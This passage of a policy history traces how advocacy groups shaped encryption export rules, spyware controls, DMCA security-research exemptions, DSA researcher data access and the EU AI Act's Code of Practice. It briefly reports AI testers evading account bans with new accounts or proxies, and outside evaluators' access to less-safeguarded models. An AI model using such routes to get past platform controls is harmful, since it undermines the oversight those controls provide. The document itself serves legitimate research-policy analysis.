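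The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. The judges held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They added that courts should consider the code's practical function when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech. They sent the case back for the lower court to examine the new version of the export rules, without striking the rules down.

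EFF again invoked the principle that "code is speech" in 2026, against export controls on AI models, but the principle has weaker legal support than the slogan suggests. In Junger, an appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code but left open how much regulation the government can justify. The stronger ruling, that export licensing was unconstitutional, comes from a withdrawn opinion.

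### The rule of January 2000

The administration announced a much wider relaxation on 16 September 1999, and Commerce circulated a draft in November. The draft freed some published source code from review, but only if it was "not subject to any proprietary commercial agreement or restriction". Products developed from the freed code would remain under US export rules. Gilmore (1999) told a cryptography mailing list that "the large print granteth and the small print taketh away". He argued that Commerce could simply exempt published encryption software.

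A second draft, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised Draft of the BXA's Proposed Encryption Regulations* (2000), followed in December. In it, officials said they had made substantial changes to reflect comments on the first draft. The law firm Steptoe & Johnson reported that officials had sent the second draft to selected industry groups.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January and let companies export encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government users after a technical review. Products that officials classed as retail could also go to governments. Anyone could post published source code without review by sending the Commerce Department the web address or a copy, unless the author had an express agreement for licence fees or royalties on products made from it. An author with such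 an agreement could export the code on similar terms under another provision. It was now clear that ordinary copyright did not disqualify code, and foreign developers could build on the code without a US review.

The rule also changed access inside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000), foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed an export licence to work on encryption. The exception did not cover citizens of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria, and exports to those seven countries remained illegal.

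In *Civil Liberties Groups Say New Encryption Export Regulations Still Have Serious Constitutional Deficiencies* (2000), the ACLU, EFF and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the rule a step in the right direction. They objected that people still had to notify the government before publishing code online, though not on paper, and that officials kept wide discretion over the licences still required. They said they would continue their lawsuits.

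### Who changed the rule

Civil liberties groups had asked for freer encryption, the government relaxed its rules, and many more people could then lawfully obtain or publish it. That satisfies three steps of the four-step test. The remaining step, tracing the rule changes to those groups, is difficult because there was also other pressure on the government to relax them.

Industry strongly wanted the relaxation and had supporters in Congress. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, which would have sharply reduced the government's power to require export licences, had 258 co-sponsors in the 435-seat House of Representatives. Two House committees had approved much more restrictive versions, so the bill might not have passed in its original form. Still, the administration opposed the bill and had good reason to offer some relaxation before Congress acted.

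Foreign competition also weakened the case for controls. A survey in December 1997 found DES in 281 foreign encryption products, which buyers could choose if they could not get an American one. In the January rule, the government promised to protect US exporters if the European Union freed encryption trade among its members. In October 2000, Commerce loosened the controls again, this time for exports to the EU and eight other countries. Electronic commerce added to the pressure because online shops needed to protect payments from customers in many countries. Officials listed promoting it among the aims of the new policy.

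The claim that civil liberties groups changed the rule for commercial products is unproven. Companies had money, support in Congress and a direct interest in selling products with longer keys. The Commerce Department did not have to seek public comments before issuing the rule, but it invited them once the rule was in force. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Public Comments on Encryption Rule* (2000) lists 19 submissions, mostly from trade associations and companies such as IBM and Microsoft. EFF, the ACLU and EPIC are not on the list.

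The evidence that public-interest advocates influenced the rules is stronger for published source code. Bernstein had sued over the licensing of such code, and six months after the panel ruled for him, Commerce offered to stop requiring export licenses for much of it. Gilmore then objected to the draft's conditions, and the final text loosened them. The Congressional Research Service lists privacy groups and Internet proponents, along with companies, among the critics whose objections preceded the changes. Commerce said it was partly taking account of open-source software development, in which programmers share their code. Some companies wanted that too, and no published record shows that officials acted because of the lawsuit. But the government faced a rehearing on whether it could require licenses for source code, which gave it an obvious reason to stop requiring them for most of what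 Bernstein wanted to publish.

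## Surveillance software, security research and platform data, 2013–2025

In the 1990s civil liberties groups fought export controls on encryption. Twenty years later some rights groups asked for export controls on spyware, because European companies were selling it to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists.

### Export controls on intrusion software

In 2012 Privacy International, a London charity, threatened to sue the British government over exports of the spyware FinFisher. Officials replied that the maker already needed a licence to sell it outside the EU, but only because it contained controlled encryption. The following year, according to Export Law Blog, Britain proposed a control on intrusion software itself to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that keep common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses.

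The members agreed to it by consensus in December 2013, along with a control on systems for monitoring internet traffic. Maurer (2016), in a briefing for the US Congress, stressed that Wassenaar targets no particular country and that members cannot veto each other's exports. Each government therefore decides which spyware sales to license. Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* cautiously welcomed the new controls. The charity's campaign may well have prompted the British proposal, but the main evidence for that is the order of events.

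The trouble came from the definition of intrusion software, which covered software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that either extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. Members controlled the systems used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with such software, and the technical know-how for developing it, but not the software itself. Spyware companies sell such systems, but a security firm testing a bank's network uses similar ones, and a researcher proving that a flaw is real has to make the program run outside instructions, as an attacker would.

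In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the Commerce Department's export office under a new name, proposed to write the controls into US rules. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exemptions. The Government Contractor noted that the controlled know-how included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation" of computers. Published information would have remained uncontrolled, as encryption source code in printed books had in the 1990s. A researcher could therefore have posted an attack technique publicly, but might have needed a licence to explain it privately to the foreign company whose product was at risk.

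The bureau received more than 250 comments. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the language was overbroad and vague, that it would directly affect his research, and that the bureau's published answers to questions had fixed neither problem. The software industry also objected, in BSA's *Comments on Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), as did digital rights groups such as EFF. In December 2015, 125 members of the House of Representatives asked the White House to reconsider. The administration announced in March 2016 that it would seek changes to the Wassenaar agreement instead of finishing the rule. Its delegation included outside specialists such as Katie Moussouris, who had set up Microsoft's programme of rewards for reporting software flaws. The other members agreed to the main changes in December 2017.

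| What the control covers | 2013 wording | 2017 wording | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and software | "Operation" of intrusion software, or "communication with" it | "Command and control" of intrusion software | Makers of defensive products that exchange data with malware in order to study or block it |
| Update tools | No specific exception | Exempts tools that only install updates the device's owner or operator has authorised | Software companies |
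| Technical know-how | All know-how for developing intrusion software | Exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response | Researchers and emergency response teams |

The exemption for vulnerability disclosure covers finding a flaw, reporting it and analysing it with whoever is responsible for fixing it. It does not depend on the researcher's employer or qualifications.

The United States adopted the revised controls in an October 2021 interim rule that took effect the following March. The rule let exporters send most controlled items to most countries without a licence. With limited exceptions, they still needed a licence to supply governments in several dozen countries that Washington had listed over national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes. They also needed one if they had reason to know that the buyer would break into systems without their owners' permission.

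Security researchers got an exception close to the one they had requested. There is better evidence that their objections caused this change than there is for the encryption rules, because the US government withdrew a draft after the comments and then took some of its critics to the negotiations. But large companies and many members of Congress wanted the same thing, so the change cannot be attributed to researchers alone. The outcome did not widen access much inside the United States, because the 2015 draft never took effect and American researchers mostly kept a freedom they already had. Researchers in the EU gained more, because the EU had applied the 2013 wording since the end of 2014.

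The rights groups had less success with their original aim. New America's *Stopping the Unlawful Trade of Surveillance Tech* (2014) described a letter that urged Wassenaar members to go further, and New America and other groups separately recommended that Washington align its export rules with its human rights policy. The controls did give governments a new licensing power. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, which then needed approval for each sale outside the EU. But licensing did not prevent abuse when governments approved the sales. Israel, which applies the Wassenaar lists without being a member, licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) concluded that many difficult problems remained in controlling offensive security tools this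 way.

### Copyright exemptions for security research

American security researchers also faced an obstacle in copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, which include the software in cars and voting machines. Someone who decrypts that software to look for flaws can break the law without pirating anything.

Every three years the US Copyright Office invites petitions for temporary exemptions. The decision depends on whether the ban harms lawful uses of a class of works, or probably will in the next three years (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress issues the rule. The number of exemptions has grown from two to more than two dozen (U.S. Copyright Office,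 *Section 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024).

A group of computer scientists asked for a copyright exemption for security research in the rulemaking round that ended in 2015. The group included Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip two decades earlier. They won an exemption for consumer devices, voting machines, vehicles and some medical devices. It applied only if the research broke no other law, so a researcher who violated a computer-crime statute could also be liable under copyright law.

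Petitioners returned to ask for the removal of these limits. In 2018, after the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in support, the Librarian dropped the list of devices. In the next round, J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and others asked for broader protection. The code-hosting company GitHub backed them, and its *FUD chills* (2021) argued that ambiguous rules and possible criminal liability were discouraging people from looking for security holes. The Librarian then removed the condition about other laws but warned that researchers could still be liable under them.

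Influence is easier to trace here than in most rulemaking because someone has to petition for any change, and the Register publishes a long recommendation that answers the petitioners' arguments. Support from GitHub and the Justice Department surely helped, but the researchers had made the request, supplied the examples and were likely to use the result.

The same procedure gave AI researchers much less. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) reported that Jonathan Weiss had petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. The proposal became broader during the round. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that an industry-backed security group and the academics Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre wanted it to cover good-faith research into "trustworthiness",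 not just security or safety. That would have included tests for biased or sexually explicit output and for copyright infringement.

In October 2024 the Copyright Office refused to back a proposed exemption for AI security research from section 1201, the DMCA's anti-hacking provision. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Register, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that the trustworthiness of AI systems mattered but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address them. A colleague of Perlmutter's told IPWatchdog that the Office was taking no position on whether such research was desirable (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The National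 Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises the Register, had taken a different view in its letter on the proposal (NTIA, 2024).

The Register seems to have been right about the law. A researcher who tests a car already has the car, so the obstacle is the digital lock. But a chatbot runs on the company's servers, and a copyright exemption does not oblige the company to reopen a tester's account after closing it.

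Although the Office refused the exemption, Alger (2024) reported in Security Magazine that it had said, after repeated requests from the Hacking Policy Council, that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, had joined the request. Its *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains that banned testers sometimes open new accounts or use proxy servers to continue, and that they had not known whether this counted as getting round a digital lock. The Office's reading should reassure them, though it doesn't bind a court the way an exemption would.

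Computer-crime law remained a problem for researchers who test AI systems. The Justice Department has a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne (2025) told the White House that the policy does not explicitly cover AI tests for harms other than security flaws. In January 2026, HackerOne launched a framework that companies can use to authorise such tests, but it protects researchers only where a company adopts it (HackerOne, 2026).

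A new round began in June 2026. On 28 October the U.S. Copyright Office said that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, which had drawn opposition and needs a fuller hearing. Its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research among the renewals, so that exemption should continue until October 2030. The Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and will take comments on them until 22 March 2027. Its announcement names only one of the ten, on software repair, so it is unclear whether AI research is being considered again.

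Congress may also change who runs the process. In June 2026 the House passed a bill that would make the Register of Copyrights a presidential appointee and transfer several of the Library of Congress's powers to the Register. Joe Mullin of EFF, writing in Techdirt, warned that the bill would make the Copyright Office more political and weaken the few checks that protect the public interest.

### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

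Researchers who study social media depend on the companies even more than chatbot testers do, because most of the evidence is in the companies' databases. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act created a legal right of access to some of that evidence. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the research must concern "systemic risks" such as illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights or children.

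The European Commission's 2020 proposal for the Digital Services Act would have given platform data only to researchers affiliated with academic institutions. Non-profits objected, since much of the investigative work on platforms came from outside universities. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, had collected Instagram posts from volunteers to study how the app ranked them. It ended the project in 2021, saying that Facebook had threatened it, and campaigned for the new law to protect public-interest research. In January 2022 the European Parliament voted to extend access to non-profit bodies, and the final law, adopted that October, made some of them eligible.

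Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers' access to platform data depends on whether the data is already public. Article 40(12) covers public data, and the European Commission (2025) confirms that it applies to people at non-profit organisations who meet conditions such as independence from commercial interests. The platform itself handles their requests. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, for which a national regulator must first vet the researcher. Applicants must belong to a research organisation as EU copyright law defines it. That definition includes a non-profit institute whose main purpose is research, but probably not a campaign group that publishes an occasional study. As Tech Policy Press pointed out, the definition has no geographical limit, which helps researchers abroad but worries people concerned about personal data leaving the EU.

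The vetting route could not open before the Commission adopted a delegated act, a detailed regulation made under powers that a law gives it. The Commission consulted on a draft, and CELE, an Argentine research centre, commented jointly with InternetLab, a Brazilian one, according to CELE's *Data Access for Researchers*. The Commission adopted the act in July 2025, and it took effect on 29 October. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, surveyed researchers about their needs, and its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) reports that 82% of respondents worked at universities and 12% at non-governmental organisations.

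Only the regulator in a platform's home country can order it to hand over non-public data, and most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide written after the Irish regulator issued guidance in February 2026, says that the regulator had not made any such order and had reportedly rejected one application. A platform that receives an order can still ask for changes and go to mediation.

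Public data has produced more conflict. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access. X had approved only 4.7% of requests. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, point out that X offered researchers the equivalent of a service anybody could buy for $5,000 or more a month, so the Commission was enforcing free public-interest access to something X already sold. The Commission also treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay and held that eligible researchers may scrape (automatically collect) public pages without asking first, as the German news site Netzpolitik reported in *Digital Services Act*.

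Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit that monitors elections, then won access to X's data in court. It had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue, but on 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give it public data without volume limits until the end of June, for research on the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) explain in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the court treated Article 40(12) as a right that researchers can enforce themselves, in the country where they are based. The 2020 proposal would not have given this right to groups outside academia.

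In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan in which X promised free access, faster decisions and terms of service that allow eligible researchers to scrape. The EU's board of national regulators had found the original plan inadequate overall, and X has six months to carry out the revised one. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, is cautious because a public tracker of applications to X listed no researcher who had obtained direct access. The data that researchers receive from platforms can also be incomplete. Studies cited by Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, found that the platforms' research interfaces left out about half of the content shown on Instagram's Explore page and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed.

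The right now extends to ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, finds the label odd and says it was used because the law has no category for large AI services. Newly listed services have four months to comply, so around the end of 2026 researchers can begin to test what Article 40 gets them from OpenAI.

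### What successful requests had in common

The groups that won changes in these disputes asked for limited ones. Each described a kind of work and showed in technical detail how the rule obstructed it. Security researchers did not ask Wassenaar to stop controlling spyware or the Copyright Office to legalise breaking every digital lock, and non-profits did not ask for platforms' databases to be open to everyone. Officials could therefore agree without giving up the rule's purpose, which is much harder when a group objects to the whole rule, as EFF did with encryption licensing.

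A limited request with good evidence can still fail if it goes to a body that cannot solve the problem. The AI researchers' request covered a defined activity and had support from another federal agency, but the Copyright Office had no power over companies that ban testers.

Companies also helped the security researchers on export controls and copyright, because they employ them and benefit from their findings. The large platforms had no comparable reason to want non-profits examining their data, so the extension of Article 40 is the clearest case here of a change that business did not need. However, the public record is less clear about why legislators agreed to it than about what AlgorithmWatch and others requested.

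Whether people must apply to use an exception seems to affect access at least as much as the exception's breadth. Researchers can use the exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and security research without permission, and argue about their limits later if someone objects. Under Article 40, most researchers must apply and wait for a decision from a regulator or the company they want to study. X rejected more than 95% of requests while the law was in force. A group that negotiates access for a defined class of users therefore also needs to settle who decides whether someone qualifies, how quickly, and what happens after a refusal.

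## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, 2021–2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate uses of AI. It would ban a few uses, such as some forms of social scoring. High-risk uses in fields such as hiring, education, policing and migration would stay legal if developers met requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. Most other uses would carry few duties. Later in the negotiations, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

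Most rights groups concentrated on the rules on uses, which govern what police forces, employers and other institutions may do to people with AI. The rules on models have more to do with whether the public can get access to a powerful system.

### Bans and rights assessments

On 30 November 2021, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and its allies published nine demands. Their statement gives 114 supporting organisations, while EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021), issued the same day, gives EDRi and 119 others.

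EDRi's coalition statement *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021) called for several new bans. It also called for anyone deploying a high-risk system to assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand and to put the result in a public EU database. People affected by a system would have a right to an explanation, and public-interest organisations would be able to file complaints that regulators had to investigate.

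The European Parliament took up much of this in its negotiating position of June 2023. National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, wanted fewer restrictions on police use of AI. The two sides reached a deal that December.

| Practice | Coalition, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition in public places | Ban for all users, live or on recordings, without exceptions | Ban on live use; police could search recordings for serious crimes with a judge's approval | Police may use it live to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or identify suspects in serious crimes |
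| Emotion recognition | Ban | Ban for police, border authorities, employers and schools | Ban for employers and schools |
| Sorting people into sensitive groups by biometric data | Ban | Ban | Ban, with an exception for law enforcement |
| Predicting crime | Ban for police and criminal justice | Ban on systems that rely on profiling, location or past offences | Ban on profiling individuals, unless the system only supports an officer's assessment |
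| Profiling migrants for risk | Ban where it restricts asylum or makes procedures unfair | High-risk use | High-risk use |

The final bans therefore leave the state with tools that others may not use. An employer cannot use software meant to read workers' emotions, but a border guard can use it on an asylum seeker. In *Packed with Loopholes*, Day, Iwańska and colleagues (2024) object that the science behind such software is doubtful in any setting. They also fear that governments will cite the Act's exceptions to legalise police face recognition that data protection authorities had stopped under older law. Governments replied that police need the technology in emergencies such as abductions. The Act requires a court or an independent authority to approve live face recognition, though in urgent cases police can start using it and request approval afterwards.

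The exemption for national security is wider. The Act does not apply to systems that a government or a company develops or uses solely for that purpose. Governments pointed to the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. Day and colleagues answer that the EU's own Court of Justice does not accept national security as a blanket excuse and requires a justification in each case. On either reading of the treaties, an intelligence agency may now use a system that the Act forbids to everyone else, and outsiders have no obvious way of finding out.

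The rights assessment is the coalition's clearest success. The Commission's proposal did not include one, but Parliament added it after the coalition asked for it, and it survived the final negotiations. Day and colleagues say that they and their allies convinced the EU institutions that it was needed. They have an interest in claiming credit, but their account is easier to believe than most such claims because no industry group had a reason to want the assessment. The duty to carry out an assessment applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

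A city that wants to screen welfare claims with AI has to list the likely harms and plan what it will do if they occur. This requirement does not determine who may use a system, because the city does not have to show that the harms are acceptable. The negotiators removed a requirement to consult affected people, and police and migration authorities do not have to publish even a summary of their assessments.

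Companies won a concession in the same negotiations that weakened the whole scheme. Under Article 6(3), a developer whose product falls in a high-risk field can decide for itself that the product poses no significant risk, which removes most of the duties, including those of its customers. To balance this, lawmakers required the developer to register the decision and its reasons in the public database, a requirement that became one of the main disputes of 2026.

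### Lighter duties for open models

Parliament's 2023 text also worried people who publish AI models for anyone to download. It exempted many open-source components but placed the full set of new duties on large general-purpose models, open or not. In July 2023 GitHub and Hugging Face, two companies that host code and models, and four non-profits (Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future) asked for changes. They argued that rules written for companies with legal departments would stop volunteers and academic groups from releasing models. They wanted duties to match a developer's role and resources, and an assurance that putting a component in a public repository would not by itself make someone a regulated supplier.

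The final Act accommodated them to a fair extent. Article 53(2), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts developers of open models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For that reason, *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls the exclusion of open AI from the Act "largely formal".

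The relief in Article 53(2) applies only if the licence gives everyone the required freedoms. A laboratory that publishes weights for academic research only, or bars large competitors from using them, does not qualify. The Act therefore gives developers an incentive not to restrict who may use their models.

The relief does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations poses such risk, although a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act does not forbid publishing the weights, but a developer who has to control risks after release will find that harder once other people have copies.

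On the four-step test, the campaign's request and the change in the text are clear, but it is hard to establish how far the campaign caused the change. The non-profits had asked for something close to what the Act contains, and so had businesses and governments with much more weight in the Council. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models altogether, and Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models, was lobbying for lighter rules. The exemption makes it easier to release smaller models, but its effect on users is modest because many developers would probably have released them anyway.

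### How the Code of Practice was written

The Act describes the duties for general-purpose models briefly and in broad terms, and a Code of Practice supplies the detail. Companies sign the code voluntarily, and signatories may rely on it to show that they comply with the law.

Under Article 56 of the Act, the Commission's AI Office can invite model developers and national authorities to "participate" in drawing up a code. Civil society, academia and other industries "may support the process". In practice, the procedure largely followed this distinction.

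Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part in drafting the Code of Practice, and work began on 30 September 2024. The AI Office divided them into four working groups, on transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and company governance. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, led the group on technical measures. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, took written comments on each, and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025.

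Between drafts, the chairs also met the model developers in separate workshops. The Commission explained that these companies would have to carry out the Code and knew things about their models that nobody else did. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, and its German counterpart LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that everyone else had much less contact with the drafters. They reported that participants in the large online meetings could do little more than post questions and use emojis to vote for one another's.

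The companies' technical knowledge is a good reason for meeting them, but a weaker one for not meeting anyone else. A rights group with evidence of how a chatbot had treated asylum seekers also knew something the drafters did not. On Arnstein's ladder of participation, civil society participants were being consulted, while the developers came closer to bargaining, because the Code would fail if the developers refused to sign it.

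Industry has an even stronger position in JTC 21, the committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC that writes technical standards for high-risk systems. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members at the start of 2025 and found that 55% came from companies and consultancies and about a tenth from civil society. Non-profits have even less influence than these figures suggest, because national standards bodies cast the formal votes. The 2021 coalition had warned of this problem, calling the standards organisations "opaque private bodies largely dominated by industry actors" and asking lawmakers to confine them to genuinely technical matters.

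### Fundamental rights, from the third draft to the final Code

The third draft of the Code named four risks that every signatory with a very capable model had to assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. The drafters put risks to fundamental rights, and sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, in an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration".

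Sixteen organisations and individuals who had worked on the Code protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They included the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, the children's rights group 5Rights and The Future Society, which works on AI safety. Their letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, said that companies would now choose which risks to examine instead of having to look for them, and that under the draft outside assessors would be limited to the risks the company had identified.

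The letter also answered arguments for the third draft. One was that the draft made compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks ignored human rights and child abuse material, so building on them would leave the same gap. Another was that harm to rights arises when somebody builds a model into a product, such as a hiring tool, so the product's maker should deal with it. The signatories replied that some of the harm comes from how a developer trains the model, and that the Act gives duties to both developers and product makers.

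The hardest argument concerned the Act's definition of a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as much as a new one can, so on this reading discrimination does not qualify. The signatories pointed out that the definition also lists effects on fundamental rights. They could also cite a letter of 25 March 2025 in which several of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act rejected the drafters' reading.

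The text partly supported both sides. The drafters were probably right that many rights problems are not specific to powerful models. That is a reason for a company to rule out a particular risk after assessing it, but the third draft let companies skip the assessment. The final Code roughly adopts the middle position that companies should assess such risks before ruling them out.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
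|---|---|---|
| The four named risks | Companies must assess them | Companies must assess them |
| Fundamental rights | Companies may consider them | Companies must draw up a list of possible risks that covers fundamental rights, then decide which are systemic |
| Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults | Companies may consider them | Examples of what companies should think about when they draw up the list |
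| Outside assessment | Covers the risks the company has identified | Still covers only the risks the company has identified |

The signatories had asked for these risks to be put on the list that every company must assess. Instead, they got a requirement that companies search for them. A developer can do the search, conclude that its model's bias is not a systemic risk, and stop there. The change closely matches the signatories' complaint and came within four months of it, but it also matches the complaint of the lawmakers, whom the Commission had more reason to fear. No published record shows which complaint led to the change. It affects what companies must examine but not who may use the models.

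### Vetted users and outside evaluators

Another part of the Code bears much more directly on access. Signatories must keep systemic risks at an acceptable level, and the final text gives examples of how. They can filter the training data or train the model to refuse some requests. They can also stage access by limiting it to vetted users at first, widening it as experience accumulates, or holding back the weights. If a risk remains unacceptable, the company must restrict the model, withdraw it or not release it.

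This gives vetted access an official place in European AI governance, but the Code contains no criteria for choosing the vetted users. A company that turns somebody away doesn't have to give reasons or offer an appeal. A European hospital that needs a restricted model to test its own network's defences depends on the developer's judgment, just as it would without the Code.

Neither the 2021 coalition nor the signatories of the March letter had asked for staged release. The idea more likely came from company practice, such as OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, since the drafters defended their text as close to what companies already did. The two groups also didn't ask for safeguards for people whom staged release would exclude, perhaps because rights groups were mostly worried about what powerful institutions would do with AI.

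Signatories to the Code must have qualified independent evaluators examine a model's systemic risks, in addition to doing their own tests. A signatory is exempt if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory searches early and publicly for an evaluator and cannot find one.

After release, a signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version. This includes access to the model's written reasoning and to a version with few or no safeguards, which ordinary customers never see. The company must publish its criteria for judging applications. It must also promise not to sue evaluators over their tests or findings if they act in good faith, for instance by leaving users' private data alone and giving the company time to fix what they find. American AI researchers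 had failed to get comparable protection from the US Copyright Office nine months earlier.

Civil society wanted independent assessment. The March signatories counted it among the Code's benefits and objected only that it would cover too little. On paper, this part of the Code most clearly gives new people access. But the company still decides which applicants qualify and what number is "adequate", and researchers who study platforms under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act have already seen how much depends on that decision. The exemption for comparably safe models could also remove much of the duty, since companies release many small updates.

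The Code binds only companies that sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties, but it can propose other ways of doing so, which need not include free access for outside evaluators.

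### The Omnibus

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year delay because the rules were unclear and overlapping. That November the Commission proposed amending the Act through an "omnibus", an EU law that changes several others at once and normally makes technical corrections.

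Before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, over 133 organisations and experts had urged it not to reopen the Act, by EDRi's count. In April 2026, 41 organisations signed a further letter calling on the EU institutions to reject the Omnibus altogether. They complained that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and held no adequate public consultation. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) says the Commission had instead organised "reality check" meetings and invited mainly companies. (ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, helps non-profits defend civic freedoms.) The Act provides for an Advisory Forum with civil society members, but the Commission had not yet set it up. WKO's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026) reports that the forum first met on 19 June 2026, with 174 members. Parliament had approved the Omnibus three days earlier, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according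 to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

The groups lost on the main point. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains in its recitals that the technical standards were late, that many member states had not appointed their authorities, and that applying the rules on time would have raised costs without justification. The Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, adds the aim of making Europe more competitive.

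The point about standards has some force, because a company cannot follow an unfinished standard. EDRi and eight other groups argued in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission should have supplied guidance and money instead. It is also awkward that companies got the delay because of late work by a committee they dominate, though no evidence suggests that they made the work late on purpose.

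The delay lets employers, schools and police forces use high-risk systems for longer without the Act's safeguards. Some can do so indefinitely, because a developer that sells even one unit before the new date can go on selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

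The groups did better on registration. The Commission had wanted to delete the duty to register products that developers exempt from the high-risk rules under Article 6(3). Regulators could still have asked a company for its reasoning, but, as EDRi pointed out, they would not have known which companies to ask. Parliament and the Council both rejected the deletion. The adopted text calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", which is the argument the groups had made. ECNL claims the result as a success for civil society, and that seems fair, since no company stood to gain from it. However, lawmakers dropped two entries from the public record, the summary of a developer's grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where it sells the product. They cited the cost to companies and the products' low risk, though outsiders would want to check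 whether the risk is low.

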